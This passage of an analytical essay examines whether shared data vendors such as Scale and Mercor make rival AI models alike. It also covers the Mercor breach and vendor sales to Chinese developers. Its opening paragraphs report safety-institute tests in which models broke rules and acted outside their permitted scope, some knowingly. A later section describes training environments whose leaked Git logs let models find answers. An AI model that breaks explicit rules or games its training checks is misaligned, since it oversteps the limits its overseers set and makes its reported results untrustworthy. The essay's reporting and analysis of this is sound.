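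The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested models for cheating, using cybersecurity exercises. It counted any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. A monitoring model read the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions. The institute treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that every model tested cheated at least once, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Models from rival developers therefore share some tendency to cheat, although Gray Swan's results show that its strength varies greatly.

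How a model cheats could reveal more about its training than how often it cheats. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. If several developers had bought the same faulty RL environment, their models might all exploit the same unusual loophole, even if they cheated at very different rates overall.

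### Other reasons for models to be alike

A shared vendor is one of at least eight plausible causes of likeness, and each predicts a somewhat different pattern:

| Cause | Which models become alike | In what respects |
|---|---|---|
| Common web text | All of them, including base models | Facts, clichés and popular misconceptions |
| Published methods | Those of any developer that adopts the method, after publication | Behavior that the method is meant to produce |
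| Staff changing companies | Those of the old and new employers, after the move | Practices that neither company has published |
| Public leaderboards | Those of developers competing for a high rank | Whatever the leaderboard rewards |
| Training on a rival's outputs | The later model comes to resemble the earlier one | Phrasing, refusals and errors, including odd ones |
| People's common tastes | Those of every developer that trains on human ratings | Length, layout and agreement with the user |
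| Laws | Those of companies operating in the same countries | Forbidden subjects |
| A shared vendor | Those of the vendor's clients, while they buy from it | Judgments that the clients' guidelines leave open |

Training on the same web text probably explains many of the river metaphors and some of the shared mistakes, but not the glowing book reviews. Published methods and people changing jobs have certainly spread safety practices between companies. xAI describes its refusal training as similar to a method OpenAI published, and Amanda Askell worked on the ideas behind both InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant. Visitors to leaderboards such as LMArena reward headings and lists and vote against refusals. That would push developers toward the same layout and fewer refusals, but it would do little to make their agents equally honest.

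Training on rivals' outputs could explain some of the closest resemblances. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Such training may account for the phrases that Jiang and colleagues found in both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, but both models could also have learned them from advertisements on the web. OpenAI's models tended to resemble other companies' models more than most models did. This could be because many developers trained on ChatGPT's answers, but Alibaba's Qwen models showed the same tendency. Jiang and colleagues say the causes remain unclear and suggest shared data pipelines or contamination from model-written text.

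Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba appears among the reported clients of the main vendors, so they can serve as a rough comparison group. DeepSeek-V3 was about as similar to GPT-4o as to one of Alibaba's models, and both scores were near the top of the range. The companies may still have had a vendor in common, because client lists are incomplete, but the result suggests that models can become this similar in style without one.

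### A comparison that would isolate vendors

To separate a vendor's influence from the other causes, researchers would need to compare pairs of developers that share a supplier with pairs that don't, before and after someone switches. Suppose developers A and B both buy from one vendor, and then A leaves. The estimate would be

vendor effect = (change in likeness between A and B) − (average change for pairs whose suppliers stayed the same)

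If the similarity between A's and B's answers fell from 0.80 to 0.76 while the similarity between other pairs rose from 0.78 to 0.79, the effect of no longer sharing a vendor would be −0.04 − 0.01 = −0.05. Subtracting the other pairs' change removes the effect of anything that influenced all developers equally, such as a popular new training method. Researchers would need to use the same prompts throughout, measure style, borderline refusals and cheating separately, and adjust for accuracy, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Their main analysis has no variable for data vendors, but researchers who knew the vendors' client lists could add one.

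When developers publish both a base model and a chat version, researchers can also compare the base models, which vendors' ratings don't affect. If two companies' base models diverged as much as their chat versions did, the switch in vendors probably wasn't the reason.

The main obstacle to measuring vendors' influence is secrecy about which developers bought what, and when. Large developers also use several vendors at once, so outsiders would need to know how much of each developer's data came from each vendor. There are also few developers to study. Six of them form 15 pairs, but when one company switches vendors, five of those pairs change together, so they count as little more than a single observation. A company unhappy enough to change vendors may rewrite its guidelines at the same time, and the effect of the new guidelines would then look like an effect of the new vendor.

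Several vendor switches at different times would help with most of these problems. In the largest known disruption, in June 2025, several of Scale's clients cut back at about the same time, which makes it less useful for comparison. Any two clients that moved their orders to the same new vendor would also still have shared a supplier.

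## What happened when the shared supply was broken or extended

Developers have abruptly pulled back from a major vendor twice since 2025. After Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, several of Scale's other clients cut back. In spring 2026, Meta paused its work with Mercor after hackers claimed to have stolen the vendor's files. Meanwhile, American vendors have been selling to Chinese developers, which extends the shared supply to companies under very different laws. If vendors spread a common safety practice, refusals should have shifted in the models of clients that left, and Chinese models' refusals should have become more like American ones. If vendors mainly spread product-quality conventions, the models' style should have changed in the same ways. If vendors only carry out their clients' orders, leaving one should have changed little, and Chinese models should have improved only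 at whatever their developers bought data for.

No known study has compared models before and after any of these events. The evidence is mostly about what the companies did and what they seem to have feared.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale, which valued the company at more than $29 billion. By June 13, Reuters was reporting that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Antoine Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, a blog post that summarizes the Reuters story, attributes this to rival developers' worry about leaks of strategic and technical information. OpenAI and xAI also cut back their work with Scale.

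The fear of leaks was reasonable. A competitor that saw an order for 3,000 checklists on reviewing tax returns would learn where a developer's next model is supposed to improve, months before its release. Scale also had client documents that would be useful to competitors, including Google's manuals on the weaknesses of Bard.

Google had bought from Scale for years while Scale also worked for OpenAI and Meta. Then, in June 2025, a competitor came to own nearly half of Scale. Scale's clients had apparently thought that an independent vendor leaked little, or at least that its work was worth the risk. This fits fairly well with the view that vendors simply carry out their clients' instructions, but vendors could still spread tastes among clients without the clients noticing.

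The secrets that developers feared would leak probably weren't safety rules. OpenAI, for example, had already published its own, and a company that publishes its rules has little reason to leave a vendor to protect them. The fear of leaks is therefore good evidence that vendors learn about developers' plans for new abilities, but it only weakly supports the idea that they carry safety practices from one client to another.

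How much a vendor can learn also depends on how the client buys. According to The Information, OpenAI has a central team that manages its data vendors, while Anthropic has tried many different startups. At some developers, individual teams or researchers sign their own contracts, worth hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. A vendor with one such contract sees a small part of the developer's work and may not even know how the client uses the product.

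Some of Scale's lost work probably went to Mercor, Surge, Turing and Handshake AI, the competitors that Buteau expected to benefit. *Feeding the machine* reports that Mercor announced $500 million in annualized revenue in September 2025, three months after the deal. By June 2026 the figure was $2 billion, according to 茄子. But the whole market was growing, and neither figure shows which clients moved from Scale.

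Meta didn't rely on its own vendor either. It also bought from Surge, and it was still buying from Mercor in spring 2026. Meta therefore still shared suppliers with its rivals nine months after the deal that was supposed to have separated them.

The episode is a poor test because clients left one shared vendor for others, and some raters work for several vendors at once. If Scale's raters and Mercor's have much the same tastes, a client could switch between them without any visible change in its models.

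The reports on the deal don't mention any effect on safety training. The executor view would explain this, but so would the simpler possibility that nobody measured the effect. The break may also have come too late to show one. By 2025 OpenAI had a way to teach refusals without human-labeled answers, so losing Scale's raters might not have changed its models' refusals even if those raters had influenced them in 2022.

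### The breach at Mercor

On March 30, 2026, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of data from Mercor. *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, an essay by Kannegieter from the following week, gives the fullest account of the data. It allegedly included candidates' profiles, identifying information, video interviews with experts, source code and other company secrets. The leak also reportedly included workers' Social Security numbers, and class-action lawsuits followed.

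Much less is known about the developers' material. Kannegieter writes that outsiders did not know how much of the data was finished training examples or information about clients' methods, and how much concerned only the workers. No public account confirms that the hackers obtained any particular developer's methods.

Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because the hack might have exposed how AI developers build their products. It had not resumed them by July, according to 茄子, who cites Wired. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) treats Meta as a lost customer in its headline.

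Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was still 70% higher than a year earlier, and by July it was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion. It continued to list OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as its main clients. These companies may have judged that little of value had leaked, or that the risk did not justify the expense of replacing Mercor's experts. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, which suggests that clients use it mainly for its people and secondarily for its methods.

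Meta's pause is more useful for studying vendors' influence than the departure of Scale's clients. Meta is the only client known to have paused work, so its models could be compared with those of the clients that continued. And because it paused over security, it had no obvious reason to rewrite its rater guidelines at the same time.

The comparison would still be difficult. Outsiders don't know what share of Meta's data came from Mercor or what that data covered. Meta could keep training on batches it had already received and order replacements from Scale or Surge. If Mercor had supplied mainly legal and medical tasks, outsiders could learn nothing from the pause about how Meta's chatbot refuses a request.

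The files themselves could be much better evidence if they include guidelines. They might show what Mercor told raters on projects for several competing clients, a comparison that the accidental leaks from Surge and Scale were too incomplete to allow. If a refusal rule appeared in Mercor's own templates and then word for word in two clients' projects, that would be strong evidence of a common safety practice. No such comparison is public, and a company that bought the files would have good reason to keep quiet.

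Theft could also spread training methods, even if the vendor does not. The hackers allegedly asked $1 million for the data without offering exclusivity, so several developers could have bought it. That is less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day, which is over $1.5 million. Kannegieter expects developers that trail the leaders, especially in China, to try to get the files, but offers no evidence that any did.

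### What Chinese developers bought

Chinese developers can also pay American data-labeling companies, and Forbes reported that the six largest developers spend about $500 million a year with them. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), two entrepreneurs told Forbes that executives at Tencent and ByteDance had given them the estimate. It is therefore secondhand, and it covers data labeling in general, with no separate amount for RL environments or any other product.

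The vendors' own figures suggest a smaller trade, at least for Mercor. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, which draws on Forbes, reports that Mercor's chief executive confirmed it has Chinese clients but said they bring in less than 1% of revenue. At June's annualized rate of $2 billion, that would be under $20 million a year, or less than 4% of the estimated $500 million. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI devt* (2026) puts the share at about 2% of second-quarter revenue for one unnamed vendor. If that vendor is Mercor, its Chinese sales would be about $40 million a year, still only 8% of the estimate. Either other vendors make most of the sales or the estimate is too high.

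The newsletter ChinaTalk investigated the trade and named nine companies on November 11, 2026: Mercor, Surge, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The type of work and the strength of the evidence varied by company. Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* reports separately on Appen. Mercor hopes to win more of this business with its planned Asian office.

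The best-described order is for coding. ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold RL environments for software engineering to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages between Mercor and an Alibaba employee that suggested Alibaba had made purchases, but didn't say what it had bought.

Mercor has published results from training one of Alibaba's models, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on 1,928 tasks prepared by Mercor's specialists. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the share the model solved on its first try rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. This shows that such data can improve a model, but Mercor doesn't mention a sale to Alibaba in its guide and could have trained the model on its own as a demonstration.

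The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments played a major role in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. There is no public record of either sale, so both claims rest on SemiAnalysis's judgment.

None of the orders EconoTimes describes was for red-team data, refusals or ratings of harm. ChinaTalk's safety concern was about dangerous skills. It warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have harmful uses, but didn't establish that the vendors had sold any such environments. It also cautioned that coding practice doesn't necessarily teach a model to hack.

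The data Chinese developers buy at home has a similar emphasis. 虎嗅网 reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a record of one user's behavior in an app, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of someone doing an office task. The founder of one profitable app company asked a friend at DeepSeek where the technology was heading, and the friend advised selling data instead.

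On this evidence, the vendors that extended the supply to China seem most likely to have been filling orders. Developers paid for better coding and apparently got it. But no one has measured whether Chinese models' refusals or style changed after the purchases, and the sellers and buyers had little reason to report on either. Any change would also be hard to attribute to the vendors, because Chinese law dictates some refusals and several Chinese developers have been accused of training on American models' answers, which would make their models' style more like that of American models anyway.

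The sales provide the best evidence that vendors reuse products across clients. Forbes described standardized datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers, and ChinaTalk said that vendors may adapt or reuse environments. Forbes also reported that ready-made data can save Chinese developers time testing ways to train. A dataset that earlier clients found useful probably contains some of what those clients learned, even if the vendor never shows anyone a document. None of these accounts names two developers that bought the same dataset.

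The reported sale to Alibaba also makes its newer Qwen models less useful as a comparison group of models trained without the main vendors.

### Why Chinese clients might depend more on a vendor

A vendor's habits should matter most when the client gives few instructions, and some Chinese developers may give few on safety. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that each of the main Chinese developers has only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. A team that small would struggle to write detailed guidelines for every purchase, let alone check thousands of graders. CMLKevin and Sun run a Chinese AI safety community and were looking for partners and donors to audit environments, so they had an interest in describing the need as large.

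Their complaint is about domestic vendors. Two-thirds of the environments that Xiaomi released from the training of its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their Git logs, the records of changes to a program. A model may be able to find the answer there instead of working it out. It is unknown whether the American vendors' environments are any harder to cheat on.

China's domestic supply is growing quickly. Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese developers in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one, according to Dagher. By September UniPat, a Chinese vendor less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba as the rumored lead investor and Tencent also taking part. If Alibaba invests, Chinese developers that compete with it will have the same reason to avoid UniPat that Google had to avoid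 Scale.

### The response in Washington

American politicians have treated the vendors' sales to Chinese developers as a national security issue. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in August 2026 that vendors must stop working for Chinese developers if they want government contracts. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) names the four vendors as Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing, none of which responded to the New York Post's questions. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the pressure a sign of American anxiety. In October, *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026) covered another warning about the risk to national security and American leadership in technology.

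McCaul's demand had no legal force, and Dagher wrote in September that virtually no law governed these sales. The Justice Department already bars companies from selling Americans' personal data in bulk to China, but the rule excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, so it doesn't cover most environments and expert-written tasks. Dagher proposes a new executive order to cover them. It would ban direct sales to listed Chinese developers and require vendors to find out who owns any other customer and what that customer plans to train. Public datasets would stay exempt, so Chinese developers could keep using Anthropic's published red-team attacks.

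China may impose its own limits. Its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, about restricting transfers of important training data abroad.

By December, founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, which compete with Mercor for the same contracts, had criticized its Chinese sales, amid accusations that it was selling Chinese buyers data that belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy the two labs' models. If Mercor had resold a client's data, it would have transferred that data directly to the client's rivals. The only reported order whose contents are known was for coding environments for Alibaba, and nothing known about it indicates that any of the material came from another client.
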